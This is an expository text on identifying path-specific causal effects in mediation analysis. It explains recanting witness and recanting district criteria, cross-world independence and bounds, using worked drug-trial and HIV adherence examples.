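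The three arrows can switch one at a time in six orders, and the effect of each switch is identifiable. Here the six orders produce only two different decompositions, because switching A→Y adds 0.200 at any point. The other two effects are −0.036 and −0.096 if A→M switches before A→L, and −0.028 and −0.104 otherwise.

None of the 24 decompositions into four separate paths is fully identifiable. Each includes some version of the effect along A→L→Y alone. This effect compares two counterfactuals that differ only in $a_2$, so $a_2$ must differ from $a_4$ in one of them, which prevents identification. Daniel and colleagues show that all the path-specific effects are identifiable if L has no influence on M.

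### What goes wrong along A→L→Y

The counterfactual for A→L→Y alone is Y(0, L(1), M(0, L(0))). It uses the side effect a patient would have on the new drug as a direct influence on recovery, and the side effect the patient would have on the standard drug as an influence on adherence. The derivation fails at the first step, because L(0) and L(1) both depend on $U_L$ and we cannot multiply their probabilities. We are left with

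$$E[Y(0,L(1),M(0,L(0)))]=\sum_{l,l',m}E[Y\mid 0,l,m]\;P(m\mid 0,l')\;P(L(1)=l,\,L(0)=l').$$

The last factor is the proportion of patients with a particular pair of responses. Let q be the proportion who would have the side effect on both drugs. The known rates, 0.2 on the standard drug and 0.6 on the new one, then determine the other proportions:

| Side effect on the standard drug, L(0) | Side effect on the new drug, L(1) | Proportion of patients | Chance of adhering | Chance of recovery |
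|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.2 + q | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| No | Yes | 0.6 − q | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| Yes | No | 0.2 − q | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Yes | Yes | q | 0.5 | 0.30 |

The average recovery rate is

$$0.56(0.2+q)+0.38(0.6-q)+0.40(0.2-q)+0.30q=0.42+0.08q.$$

No experiment can measure q, but the two rates imply that it is between 0 (nobody would have the side effect on both drugs) and 0.2 (everyone who would have it on the standard drug would also have it on the new one). The recovery rate is therefore between 0.420 and 0.436, and the effect along A→L→Y is between −0.088 and −0.072. A larger trial would not narrow these ranges. We would need an assumption about q, for example that the new drug never prevents a side effect that the standard drug would have caused.

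The same unknown appears in other effects:

| Effect, measured from baseline | Formula | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A→L→Y alone | −0.088 + 0.08q | −0.088 to −0.072 |
| A→L→M→Y alone | −0.080 + 0.08q | −0.080 to −0.064 |
| Natural indirect effect through M (A→M→Y and A→L→M→Y) | −0.116 + 0.08q | −0.116 to −0.100 |

In a decomposition that adds up, q determines how much of the effect belongs to each path. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) starts with all paths active and returns them to baseline one by one, in the order A→Y, A→L→Y, A→L→M→Y, A→M→Y. With the numbers of the drug trial, their contributions are

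$$0.200,\qquad -0.016-0.08q,\qquad -0.080+0.08q,\qquad -0.036.$$

The first and last do not depend on q. The middle two always add up to −0.096, so we can learn from the trial how much harm the new drug does through side effects in this sequence, but not how much of that harm involves adherence.

The coefficient 0.08 is the product of 0.4, the amount by which the side effect lowers the chance of adhering, and 0.2, the amount by which it lowers the benefit of adhering. Without this interaction, the benefit of adhering would be the same with and without the side effect, so the coefficient would be zero and q would not matter. Linear models have no such interaction, which is why path-specific effects in them are identifiable even with a recanting witness, as Avin and colleagues note. The criterion assumes nothing about the form of the functions, so an effect that fails it may still be identifiable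 if researchers assume a particular form.

The problem of identifying the joint distribution of L(0) and L(1) also arises outside mediation analysis. In *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, Shpitser and Pearl give an algorithm for computing the probability of a combination of counterfactuals from experiments. It divides the counterfactuals into groups connected by shared exogenous variables and fails when one group requires two different values of the same variable. It therefore fails for L(0) and L(1), which share $U_L$ and require A to be both 0 and 1.

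### Two models that no experiment can distinguish

To prove that a recanting witness prevents identification, Avin and colleagues construct two Markovian models that agree on every experiment but not on a path-specific effect. Their construction also fits the graph of the drug trial, if M and Y ignore the arrows from A. In both models, A is a fair coin, and $U_L$ is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The models differ only in the function for L:

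| $U_L$ | Model 1: L(0) | Model 1: L(1) | Model 2: L(0) | Model 2: L(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, L is 1 with probability 2/3 under do(A=0) and with probability 1/3 under do(A=1). (In the printed proof, a table of the joint probabilities has the same label on all four rows, but readers can recalculate the probabilities from the function table.) M copies L. Y is 1 if L is 1, M is 1, or a second fair coin lands heads, and 0 otherwise.

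No experiment can distinguish the models. If the experimenter sets L, the function for L no longer matters, and that function is the only difference between the models. If the experimenter doesn't set L, A has a single value for each patient, whether the experimenter set it or a coin flip determined it. L then has the same distribution in both models, and so does everything that follows from L.

If the chosen path is A→L→M→Y, M copies L(1), while Y also receives L(0) directly. The outcome is therefore 1 if L(0) or L(1) is 1, or if the coin lands heads.

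- In Model 1, every value of $U_L$ makes either L(0) or L(1) equal to 1. The outcome is always 1, so its probability is 1.
- In Model 2, L(0) and L(1) are both 0 when $U_L$ is 3. This happens a third of the time, and the coin then lands tails half the time, so the outcome is 0 with probability 1/6 and 1 with probability 5/6.

The probability that Y=1 under do(A=0) is 5/6 in both models. The effect along the path is therefore 1/6 in Model 1 and zero in Model 2. Even with the results of all possible experiments, we couldn't tell whether the path has any effect.

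These two models are the extremes of what the experiments allow. Let q again be the probability that L(0) and L(1) are both 1. Because the rates 2/3 and 1/3 add up to 1, the probability that both are 0 is also q, and the path-specific probability is

$$1-\tfrac{1}{2}q.$$

The lower rate means q is at most 1/3, its value in Model 2. In Model 1, q is 0. So every model that agrees with these experiments and has the same functions for M and Y gives a value between 5/6 and 1.

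The result also holds when M is not an exact copy of L. Avin and colleagues give a more general argument in which M has as many values as L, and Y has as many values as there are combinations of L and M. If the conditional probability tables P(M | L) and P(Y | L, M) are invertible when written as square matrices, then any difference in the joint distribution of L(0) and L(1) changes the distribution of the outcome.

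### Extending the proof to any graph with a witness

A graph with a recanting witness may contain many more variables than this example. Avin and colleagues first apply the two rules until neither changes anything. Some witness R then has both a selected and an unselected outgoing arrow. They next show that an unidentifiable effect stays unidentifiable if more arrows become unselected, so they need only consider the case where a single arrow out of R is unselected. Finally, they combine functions until only the treatment, the witness, one variable on the way to the outcome and the outcome remain.

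We can also build the two models directly on the larger graph, because a function need not depend on all of its inputs. As before, let R be the tail of an unselected arrow as far downstream as possible. A path of selected arrows leads from A to R. Two routes lead from R towards Y, one beginning with the unselected arrow and the other with a selected one. Let W be the first variable where they meet, which may be Y itself.

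1. Each variable between A and R on the selected path copies the one before it.
2. R uses the function for L from Model 1 or Model 2.
3. Each variable between R and W copies the one before it on its route.
4. W is 1 if either route delivers a 1 or if a fair coin lands heads, and each variable on a path from W to Y copies the one before it.
5. Every function ignores all its other inputs.

W then receives R(0) along one route and R(1) along the other, and the probability that Y=1 is again 1 in one model and 5/6 in the other. The two models still agree on every experiment, for the same reason as before.

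Adding arrows or shared exogenous variables cannot make the effect identifiable, because the functions need not depend on them. A recanting witness therefore prevents identification in non-Markovian models too. The other half of the criterion, that the effect is identifiable when there is no recanting witness, doesn't carry over in the same way, because the first step of the edge g-formula requires $U_L$, $U_M$ and $U_Y$ to be independent of one another.

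## Models with shared exogenous variables: the recanting district criterion

Suppose again that conscientious patients in the drug trial adhere more and look after themselves better, so that M and Y share an exogenous variable. The effect along A→M→Y still has no recanting witness, but the edge g-formula, which gave −0.036 for this effect, is no longer valid.

The formula takes its recovery rates from patients who adhered to the standard drug, but we need the recovery rate on the standard drug if patients adhered as they would have on the new one. The new drug is harder to keep taking, so the patients who would adhere to it are probably more conscientious than those who adhere to the standard drug, and they would recover more often. We cannot learn from the trial how much more often, because we never observe the same patient's adherence to the new drug and recovery on the standard one.

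If we leave out L for simplicity and write U for conscientiousness, the counterfactual has the distribution

$$P(Y(0,M(1))=y)=\sum_{u,m}P(y\mid A=0,m,u)\;P(m\mid A=1,u)\;P(u).$$

If A had the same value a in both places, summing over u would give the observed distribution P(y, m | a). *Graphical models for mediation analysis* shows that when the two values differ, the sum does not reduce to anything we can observe.

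### Districts

Two measured variables are in the same district if a chain of two-headed arrows connects them. A variable without two-headed arrows is a district on its own. Much of the literature calls a district a "c-component", short for confounded component. If only M and Y share an exogenous variable in the drug trial, the districts are {A}, {L} and {M, Y}.

Tian and Pearl showed that the observational distribution splits into one factor per district, as it splits into one factor per variable in a Markovian model. Each factor is the distribution of the district's members when an experimenter sets all their parents outside the district. Suppose, for example, that frail patients are more likely to have the side effect and less likely to recover, so L and Y share an exogenous variable. Then

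$$P(a,l,m,y)=P(a)\;P(m\mid do(a,l))\;P(l,y\mid do(a,m)).$$

To compute a factor from the data, we order the variables so that causes come before effects and multiply, for each member of the district, its observed frequency given all earlier variables. Here this gives

$$P(m\mid do(a,l))=P(m\mid a,l),\qquad P(l,y\mid do(a,m))=P(l\mid a)\,P(y\mid a,l,m).$$

The frequency P(y | a, l, m) has no causal meaning on its own here, because patients with the side effect are frailer than average. Only its product with P(l | a) equals a frequency we would see in an experiment.

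An intervention on A deletes the factor for A. If we only want the distribution of Y, we can also drop every variable that doesn't influence Y. Let V* contain Y and all the variables that influence it along paths that avoid A. Then

$$P(Y(a)=y)=\sum_{V^*\setminus Y}\;\prod_{D}P\big(d\mid do(pa_D)\big),$$

where D runs over the districts of the graph restricted to V*, and $pa_D$ are the values of the parents outside D, with A set to a.

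Dropping variables can split a district. Suppose one exogenous variable affects both L and a blood test, another affects both the blood test and Y, and the blood test affects nothing. L, the blood test and Y then form one district in the full graph. But the blood test is not in V*, so L and Y are in separate districts once it is dropped, and the shared exogenous variables do not prevent identification. However, P(V) always determines the factors of the full graph's districts, but not always those of the smaller districts that remain after dropping variables.

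### The criterion

Shpitser extended the recanting witness criterion by replacing single variables with districts. A district of the graph restricted to V* is a recanting district if A has an arrow into it that begins a chosen path and an arrow into it that begins an unchosen path. These arrows may point to different members of the district, or they may be the same arrow, in which case its target is a recanting witness. If there are several treatments, both arrows must come from the same one.

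If there is no recanting district, every district D receives one treatment value $a_D$, active or baseline, and

$$P(Y_\pi=y)=\sum_{V^*\setminus Y}\;\prod_{D}P\big(d\mid do(a_D,\;pa_D\setminus a)\big).$$

The derivation has the same two steps as in a Markovian model. We first expand the nested counterfactual into a sum over the values of the intermediate variables. Counterfactuals in different districts depend on different exogenous variables, so their probabilities multiply. Then, within a district, all members have the same treatment value and their other inputs agree, so a single experiment could produce them together.

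If there is a recanting district, even the results of all possible experiments do not identify the effect. Shpitser proves this by constructing two models in which each variable is 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. Here is the construction for the effect along A→Y when L and Y share an exogenous variable U, a fair coin. M plays no role in it.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1 if exactly one of A and U is 1 | Equal to U |
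| Y | 1 if an odd number of A, L and U are 1 | 1 if exactly one of L and U is 1 |
| Results if nobody sets L | L is a fair coin and Y is always 0 | The same |
| Results if an experimenter sets L | Y is a fair coin | The same |
| Outcome with A active along A→Y only | Always 1 | Always 0 |

In Model 1, A enters Y twice, once directly and once through L. In any experiment that does not intervene on L, both entries have the same value and cancel. Activating A along A→Y changes only one of them, so the effect along A→Y is 1 in Model 1 and 0 in Model 2, although no experiment can distinguish the models. In larger districts, the shared coins also cancel because each enters twice. Shpitser adds rare random flips so that every combination of values occurs, which shows that a lack of positivity does not cause the non-identification.

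### Two separate tests

The formula above contains experimental distributions, and researchers may have only observational data. Shpitser proves that when there is no recanting district, P(V) identifies the path-specific effect if and only if it identifies the distribution of Y under do(a), from which the total effect is computed. The reason is that both formulas consist of the same district factors and differ only in the treatment values. Identification from observational data therefore requires passing two tests:

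1. The effect has no recanting district.
2. P(V) determines the total effect.

When a drug A is randomized but the mediator M and recovery Y share an unmeasured cause, the natural direct effect fails only the first test for identification. The total effect is the difference in recovery between the two arms of the trial. But the natural direct effect includes A→Y and not A→M, and both edges point into the district {M, Y}. Further experiments would not identify the natural direct effect.

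An effect can also fail only the second test. Suppose that nobody randomizes the drug, and that conscientious patients both ask for the new drug and adhere more, so A and M share an exogenous variable. M and Y are in different districts, so there is no recanting district for the natural direct effect. But the factor for M, the adherence rate under do(a), is not identifiable from P(V), because A and M form a bow-arc. An experiment does help here. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (Correa, Lee and Bareinboim, 2021) works through an example where the factor for the outcome comes from observational data and the factor for the mediator from an experiment on the treatment. For the drug, such an experiment would only have to record adherence, so it could end before anyone knows which patients recover.

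If an effect fails the first test, the researcher has to change the question, measure more variables or add assumptions. If it fails only the second, randomizing the treatment is enough to identify it.

### The drug trial with different sharing patterns

In the trial, a coin toss assigns A, so the second test is always passed. The result of the first depends on which of L, M and Y share exogenous variables. All arrows from A into the same district must use the same treatment value, so if the arrows out of A enter k districts, $2^k$ sets of paths are identifiable. The observed frequencies below are the same as before. In each row, the empty set of paths and the full set are also identifiable, and the effect along the full set is the total effect, 0.068.

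| Variables that share an exogenous variable | Districts | Identifiable sets of paths | Other identifiable effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | {L}, {M}, {Y} | 8 | All six in the earlier table |
| L and M | {L, M}, {Y} | 4 | A→Y: +0.200; the three paths through L or M: −0.132 |
| L and Y | {L, Y}, {M} | 4 | A→M→Y: −0.036; the other three paths: +0.096 |
| M and Y | {M, Y}, {L} | 4 | The two paths through L: −0.104; A→Y and A→M→Y: +0.164 |
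| All three | {L, M, Y} | 2 | None |

For the last row, one variable shared by L and M and another shared by M and Y are enough, because they form a chain. No single variable has to affect all three.

Researchers cannot tell from the data which row applies. Every pair of variables in this graph is joined by an arrow, so each sharing pattern can produce the same frequencies. Researchers have to choose the row using what they know about patients and drugs.

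Take the row where L and Y share frailty. For A→M→Y, the district {M} receives the active value and {L, Y} the baseline value, so

$$P(Y_\pi=y)=\sum_{l,m}P(l,y\mid do(A=0,m))\;P(m\mid do(A=1,l)).$$

Replacing the two factors with observed frequencies gives

$$\sum_{l,m}P(l\mid A=0)\;P(y\mid A=0,l,m)\;P(m\mid A=1,l).$$

This is the same sum as in the Markovian model, so the average recovery rate is again 0.472 and the effect is again −0.036. We can no longer learn how the side effect itself influences recovery, but we don't need to, because L and Y appear together, as they would in one experiment on the standard drug.

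The effect along A→Y cannot be identified, because it requires the probability that L(0) = l and Y(1, l, m) = y for the same patient. The edge g-formula would still return +0.200, but it applies the new drug's recovery rates among patients with the side effect to a different group. On the standard drug, 20% of patients have the side effect, and on the new drug 60% do. If the frailest patients are the first to have it, the 20% are frailer than the 60% and would do worse on the new drug than the observed rate suggests. The 80% without the side effect on the standard drug would likewise include frailer people than the 40% without it on the new drug, and would also do worse than the observed rate suggests. The direct benefit would therefore be smaller than 0.200. Shpitser describes the general phenomenon, known as "explaining away", in which having a side effect is weaker evidence of frailty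 when the drug often causes it.

### Measuring more variables

Measuring the shared cause removes the problem. If the trial recorded conscientiousness as a variable C, the two-headed arrow between M and Y would become two ordinary arrows, C→M and C→Y, and M and Y would be in separate districts. In a trial with only A, M, Y and C, the natural direct effect would then use

$$P(Y(1,M(0))=y)=\sum_{c,m}P(y\mid A=1,m,c)\;P(m\mid A=0,c)\;P(c).$$

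Measuring any variable that blocks the connection is also enough, for example one through which conscientiousness influences adherence. But if treatment influences that variable, the variable can itself become a recanting witness.

Researchers often look for one set of covariates to use in every factor, and this is stricter than necessary. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* gives an observational example with three covariates. Estimating the effect of treatment on the mediator requires adjusting for $C_2$ but not $C_3$, because adjusting for $C_3$ would create a spurious association. Estimating the effect of treatment and mediator on the outcome requires adjusting for $C_3$. No single set works for both, but the effect passes both tests, and its formula is

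$$\sum_{c_1,c_2,c_3,m}P(y\mid a,m,c_3)\;P(m\mid a',c_1,c_2)\;P(c_1)\;P(c_2)\;P(c_3\mid c_1),$$

where a is the treatment value for the direct path and a′ the value for the path through the mediator.

A variable on the way from treatment to mediator can help too, even if the shared cause stays hidden. Suppose the drug influenced adherence only through side effects, and side effects influenced recovery only through adherence. The graph would be A→L→M→Y plus A→Y, with M and Y sharing conscientiousness. The arrow from A now enters {L} rather than {M, Y}, so the district {M, Y} receives a treatment value only through A→Y. The natural direct effect is identifiable, with

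$$P(Y(1,M(0))=y)=\sum_l P(y\mid A=1,l)\;P(l\mid A=0).$$

The formula uses side effects (L) instead of adherence (M), so the researcher doesn't need to measure adherence. The usual conditions do not lead to this result, because they require Y(1, m) and M(0) to be independent among patients with the same measured covariates, and here hidden conscientiousness links the two. The result depends on the absence of the arrows A→M and L→Y, and both omissions are doubtful for a real drug.

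*Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Sample Selection Bias* (2025) considers data that cover only a selected part of the population, and applies its results to disparities in who gets onto the waiting list for a liver transplant. It proves that if there is a recanting district, a non-causal path still connects some mediator to the outcome after adjusting for the covariates and for selection. So a set of covariates that blocks all such paths also rules out recanting districts.

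### A two-month HIV treatment

Shpitser's main example concerns antiretroviral therapy for HIV. The drugs can have toxic side effects, and patients who suffer them may stop taking the drugs. If a therapy performs badly, doctors would like to know whether the drugs are weak or patients fail to take them. The model covers two months:

- $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the treatments in the first and second month.
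- $L_1$ and $L_2$ record toxicity in each month.
- $M_1$ and $M_2$ record adherence in each month.
- Y is survival.
- The patient's general health, which nobody measures, affects $L_1$, $L_2$ and Y.

The chosen paths are those on which a treatment influences adherence directly and adherence influences survival, $A_0$→$M_1$→Y and $A_1$→$M_2$→Y. With 1 for the active value and 0 for the baseline, and the inputs of Y in the order $A_0$, $A_1$, $L_1$, $L_2$, $M_1$, $M_2$, the nested counterfactual is

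$$Y\big(0,\,0,\,L_1(0),\,L_2(0,0),\,M_1(1,L_1(0)),\,M_2(1,L_2(0,0))\big).$$

Toxicity always develops as it would on the baseline treatment. Adherence responds to the active treatment and to baseline toxicity.

After removing the two treatments, we have three districts: {$L_1$, $L_2$, Y}, {$M_1$} and {$M_2$}. The only arrow from a treatment into {$M_1$} is $A_0$→$M_1$, which is chosen, and the only one into {$M_2$} is $A_1$→$M_2$, also chosen. All arrows from the treatments into {$L_1$, $L_2$, Y} are unchosen. There is no recanting district, so we obtain the distribution of the counterfactual by multiplying three factors, one per district, and summing over toxicity and adherence:

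$$P(m_1\mid do(A_0=1,l_1)),\qquad P(m_2\mid do(A_1=1,l_2)),\qquad P(l_1,l_2,y\mid do(A_0=0,A_1=0,m_1,m_2)).$$

The large district stays in one piece. Nothing in the formula requires separating the influence of toxicity on survival from that of general health.

We can turn this into a formula for observational data without identifying each factor separately. We start with the formula for the distribution of Y under the active treatment in both months, which standard algorithms provide, and change the treatment values to baseline in every factor whose district receives the baseline value.

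| Factor | District | Values for the total effect | Values for the effect through adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P(l_1\mid a_0)$ | {$L_1$, $L_2$, Y} | $a_0=1$ | $a_0=0$ |
| $P(m_1\mid a_0,l_1)$ | {$M_1$} | $a_0=1$ | $a_0=1$ |
| $P(l_2\mid a_0,a_1,l_1)$ | {$L_1$, $L_2$, Y} | $a_0=1,\ a_1=1$ | $a_0=0,\ a_1=0$ |
| $P(m_2\mid a_1,l_2)$ | {$M_2$} | $a_1=1$ | $a_1=1$ |
| $P(y\mid a_0,a_1,l_1,l_2,m_1,m_2)$ | {$L_1$, $L_2$, Y} | $a_0=1,\ a_1=1$ | $a_0=0,\ a_1=0$ |

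Multiplying the five factors with the values in the last column and summing over toxicity and adherence gives

$$\sum_{l_1,l_2,m_1,m_2}P(y\mid 0,0,l_1,l_2,m_1,m_2)\,P(m_2\mid A_1=1,l_2)\,P(l_2\mid 0,0,l_1)\,P(m_1\mid A_0=1,l_1)\,P(l_1\mid A_0=0).$$

(Shpitser's version also conditions the factor for $M_2$ on $A_0$ and $m_1$, which makes no difference because neither is a parent of $M_2$.) The effect through adherence is the average of $Y$ under this distribution minus its average under baseline treatment in both months.

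Either of two small changes to the graph makes the effect unidentifiable. If $L_2$ and $M_2$ share an exogenous variable, then $M_2$ joins the district of $L_2$ and Y. This becomes a recanting district because it receives the active value of $A_1$ through $A_1$→$M_2$ and the baseline value through $A_1$→$L_2$. If adherence in the first month ($M_1$) influences toxicity in the second ($L_2$), then $M_1$ becomes a recanting witness, because $A_0$→$M_1$→Y is chosen and $A_0$→$M_1$→$L_2$→Y is not.

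The second change seems hard to rule out in practice, since patients who skip their pills in the first month should have less toxicity in the second. The researcher can avoid this problem by counting all paths that begin with $A_0$→$M_1$ or $A_1$→$M_2$ as effects of adherence, including those that later pass through toxicity. $M_1$ then receives the active value wherever it appears, so there is no conflict. This is a slightly different effect, but arguably closer to what doctors mean when they ask how much poor adherence matters.

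### Effects within a subgroup

Researchers may want a path-specific effect for women, older patients or those who had a bad reaction to the treatment. Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019), in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects*, show that an effect can be identifiable for the population but not for its subgroups.

Consider a study with a drug A, adherence M, recovery Y and a record C of whether the patient saw a doctor in the year before. Doctors are more likely to give the new drug to patients they have seen, so C influences A. Conscientious patients are more likely to see a doctor for check-ups and to adhere to treatment. Frail patients are more likely to see a doctor because they are ill, and less likely to recover. C therefore shares one exogenous variable with M and another with Y. M and Y share none, and C has no direct effect on either.

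For the whole population, C is not in V*, and M and Y are in separate districts. The distribution of Y(1, M(0)) is

$$\sum_m\frac{\sum_c P(y,m\mid A=1,c)P(c)}{\sum_c P(m\mid A=1,c)P(c)}\;\sum_c P(m\mid A=0,c)P(c).$$

The fraction is the recovery rate among patients with adherence m if everybody received the new drug, and the last sum is the adherence rate if everybody received the standard one.

Among patients who saw a doctor, the effect is not identifiable. In this group, a patient who isn't conscientious is probably frail, since something must have led to the visit. Conscientiousness and frailty are independent in the population but dependent within this group, so M and Y behave as if they shared a cause. Conditioning on C brings it back into the graph, where it joins M and Y in one district. If C shared an exogenous variable with only one of them, the subgroup effect would be identifiable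 too.

Malinsky and colleagues give an algorithm that covers all such questions. It first adds to the graph a separate copy of the treatment for each arrow that leaves it, so that giving different values to different arrows becomes an ordinary intervention on the copies. It then proceeds in three steps:

1. Replace conditioning variables with interventions wherever this cannot change the answer. This is possible if, once an experimenter sets the variable, the value it would have taken naturally has no further bearing on the outcome.
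2. Apply the two tests to the joint distribution of the outcome and the remaining conditioning variables.
3. If the joint distribution passes, divide it by the distribution of the remaining conditioning variables.

If the joint distribution fails in step 2, the subgroup effect is not identifiable. Without the first step, the algorithm would reject some effects that are identifiable. Correa and colleagues give an example in which an unidentifiable factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

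### General counterfactuals and mixed data

Path-specific effects are one family of nested counterfactuals. Others mix hypothetical treatments with the treatment a person actually received, or combine several outcomes. Researchers may also have some experiments and not others. Correa and colleagues give a procedure for any counterfactual and any collection of observational and experimental distributions:

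1. Remove the nesting by summing over the values of the inner counterfactuals, for example $P(Y(1,M(0))=y)=\sum_m P(Y(1,m)=y,\,M(0)=m)$.
2. Add all the variables that influence those in the expression, and write each one with all its parents set to specific values.
3. Split the resulting joint probability into one factor per district.
4. Check each factor for contradictions.
5. For each factor without contradictions, look for an available distribution from which to compute it.

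The procedure fails if any factor contains a contradiction or is not determined by any available distribution. The first step is an identity that holds in every structural causal model, but it only restates the query. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) notes that the identity does not provide an experiment that would measure the joint probability on its right-hand side.

A factor can contain two kinds of contradiction. In the first, it sets the same parent to different values for two of its members. This happens when L and Y share frailty and the effect along A→Y requires P(Y(1, l, m) = y, L(0) = l), which sets A to 1 for Y and to 0 for L. A recanting witness also causes it, through a factor such as P(L(1) = l, L(0) = l′). In the second, one member takes a value different from the one it is set to for another member. This arises in questions about the treatment people actually received.

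For example, suppose again that patients choose their drug and that conscientiousness influences both the choice and adherence. Identifying the natural direct effect in the population then requires an experiment. For patients who chose drug a, we need the factor P(M(0) = m, A = a). If a is the standard drug, M(0) is the adherence we observed, so the factor is an observed frequency. If a is the new drug, we would need to know how these patients would have adhered to the standard drug, which they did not take. So observational data identify the natural direct effect among patients who chose the standard drug, but not among those who chose the new one.

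The procedure generalizes an earlier algorithm by Shpitser and Pearl, which assumes that the results of all experiments are available. Path-specific effects can be handled with methods closer to those for total effects. *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* (2020) simplifies the standard algorithm for total effects in models with hidden variables, and Robins and colleagues show that the simplified version needs only one extra step to decide whether a path-specific effect is identifiable.

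*Counterfactual Graphical Models* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2025) constructs a graph that shows every independence between counterfactuals that a causal diagram implies, including counterfactuals from conflicting interventions. It also gives three rules for transforming counterfactual expressions, which generalize the do-calculus. Other recent work extends the identification algorithm to accept counterfactual data as input, in the special cases where an experiment can produce such data.

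### What completeness means

An identification algorithm is sound if every formula it returns is correct, and complete if it returns a formula whenever the quantity is identifiable. So when a complete algorithm fails, the quantity is not identifiable. Correa and colleagues prove both properties for their procedure, Malinsky and colleagues for theirs, and Shpitser for the two tests.

Completeness is relative to what the algorithm takes as given, which is the graph, the data distributions and nothing else. If researchers know more than the graph expresses, an effect may be identifiable although the algorithm fails. Robins and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical study of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness:

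- A is whether a person takes part in a randomized trial (A=1) or lives in the same area and can buy the drug locally (A=0).
- M is whether the person takes ivermectin, and Y is the person's vision.
- Trial participants can visit a clinic that treats a dangerous side effect.

Some people are more inclined than others to accept medical care. Outside the trial, this inclination influences who takes ivermectin. Inside the trial, chance determines who takes it, but the inclination influences who visits the clinic and therefore vision. The inclination never influences both M and Y under the same value of A, so M and Y have no common cause within either group. The observed P(y | a, m) therefore equals the probability that Y(a, m) = y, and the controlled direct effect is identifiable. An algorithm that uses only the graph classifies this effect as not identifiable, because the inclination enters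 the functions for both M and Y and the graph therefore has a two-headed arrow between them. The natural direct effect remains unidentifiable, because it combines the ivermectin choices people make outside the trial with the clinic visits they make inside it.

Knowing that all functions are linear is another kind of additional information. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) gives a criterion for when a coefficient in a linear regression measures the effect along a chosen set of paths. It proves that the first condition of this criterion implies that there is no recanting district. But it stresses that the two criteria answer different questions, since the recanting district criterion allows functions of any form and assumes that researchers could measure any variable in the graph.

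Correa and colleagues assume that each available experiment reports the joint distribution of all measured variables, so the completeness proof doesn't apply when a dataset covers only some of them, as in the example of Kivva and colleagues. No algorithm checks whether the graph is correct, either. In the drug trial, a researcher who omits the two-headed arrow between L and Y gets a formula for the effect along A→Y and a value of +0.200, with no warning about the error.

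## The untestable independence between counterfactual worlds

A researcher who had run every experiment on the variables in a graph could still leave out a two-headed arrow that changes a path-specific effect. The derivation of the edge g-formula multiplies the probabilities of counterfactuals under conflicting interventions. For the natural direct effect, Y(1, m), recovery on the new drug with adherence set to m, must be independent of M(0), adherence on the standard drug. Researchers call this cross-world independence. No experiment on A and M can test it, because no patient can start both treatments from the same state.

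### Two readings of the same graph

Leave out side effects for the moment, so that the graph is A→M→Y plus A→Y, with no two-headed arrows. In a Markovian model, this graph stands for equations with independent exogenous variables:

$$M(a)=f_M(a,U_M),\qquad Y(a,m)=f_Y(a,m,U_Y).$$

Because $U_M$ and $U_Y$ are independent, Y(1, m) is independent of M(0) as well as M(1). Much of the literature calls this model a nonparametric structural equation model with independent errors, or NPSEM-IE.

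Robins proposed a weaker reading in 1986, under the name "finest fully randomized causally interpretable structured tree graph" (FFRCISTG). Independence then holds only among counterfactuals that a single intervention could produce together. As Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, prove, this means that A, M(a) and Y(a, m) are mutually independent for each choice of a and m. The two readings compare as follows:

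| Independent of each other? | Independent errors | FFRCISTG |
|---|---|---|
| Y(1, m) and M(1) | Yes | Yes |
| Y(0, m) and M(0) | Yes | Yes |
| Y(1, m) and M(0) | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Y(0, m) and M(1) | Yes | Not necessarily |

*Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) draws the weaker reading with two-headed arrows between counterfactuals from different treatment levels.

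Independent errors restrict the distribution much more than the weaker reading does. If all variables are binary, each person has seven of these values: A, M(0), M(1) and four versions of Y. Their joint distribution has 127 free parameters. The weaker reading imposes 14 restrictions, which leaves 113. Independent errors leave only 19: one for A, three for the pair of M values and fifteen for the four versions of Y.

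Yet both readings give the same predictions for every experiment on A and M, including the truncated factorization. The difference is easy to miss because "structural causal model" has two meanings. According to *Causal Inference* (2025), a comparison of three causal frameworks, some authors include independent errors in the definition and others do not, and Pearl's textbook contains both versions.

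### The mediation formula

Under independent errors, we can compute the average of Y(1, M(0)) in three steps:

$$\begin{aligned}
E[Y(1,M(0))]&=\sum_m E[Y(1,m)\mid M(0)=m]\;P(M(0)=m)\\
&=\sum_m E[Y(1,m)]\;P(M(0)=m)\\
&=\sum_m E[Y\mid A=1,M=m]\;P(M=m\mid A=0).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the law of total probability. The second line, the cross-world step, replaces the recovery rate of patients who would have had adherence m on the standard drug with the recovery rate of all patients. The third line replaces experimental quantities with observed frequencies. It needs only independences within one intervention, which an experimenter can check by setting A and M. The result is Pearl's mediation formula, a special case of the edge g-formula.

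### What the data say without the cross-world step

Without the second line, the data no longer determine E[Y(1, M(0))], but they still limit it. Suppose M and Y are binary, and write

$$p_m=P(M=m\mid A=0),\qquad r_m=P(Y=1\mid A=1,M=m).$$

Under the weaker reading, $p_m$ is the proportion of people with M(0) = m and $r_m$ the proportion with Y(1, m) = 1. The data do not show how far these groups overlap. The overlap is at most the size of the smaller group, and at least $p_m+r_m-1$ if that is positive. Adding the overlaps for m = 0 and m = 1 gives the bounds that Robins and Richardson derived:

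$$\sum_m\max(0,\,p_m+r_m-1)\;\le\;E[Y(1,M(0))]\;\le\;\sum_m\min(p_m,\,r_m).$$

Subtracting E[Y | A=0] gives bounds on the natural direct effect. Every value within these bounds is possible, because M(1) can be independent of everything else while M(0) and Y(1, m) overlap to any degree the proportions allow.

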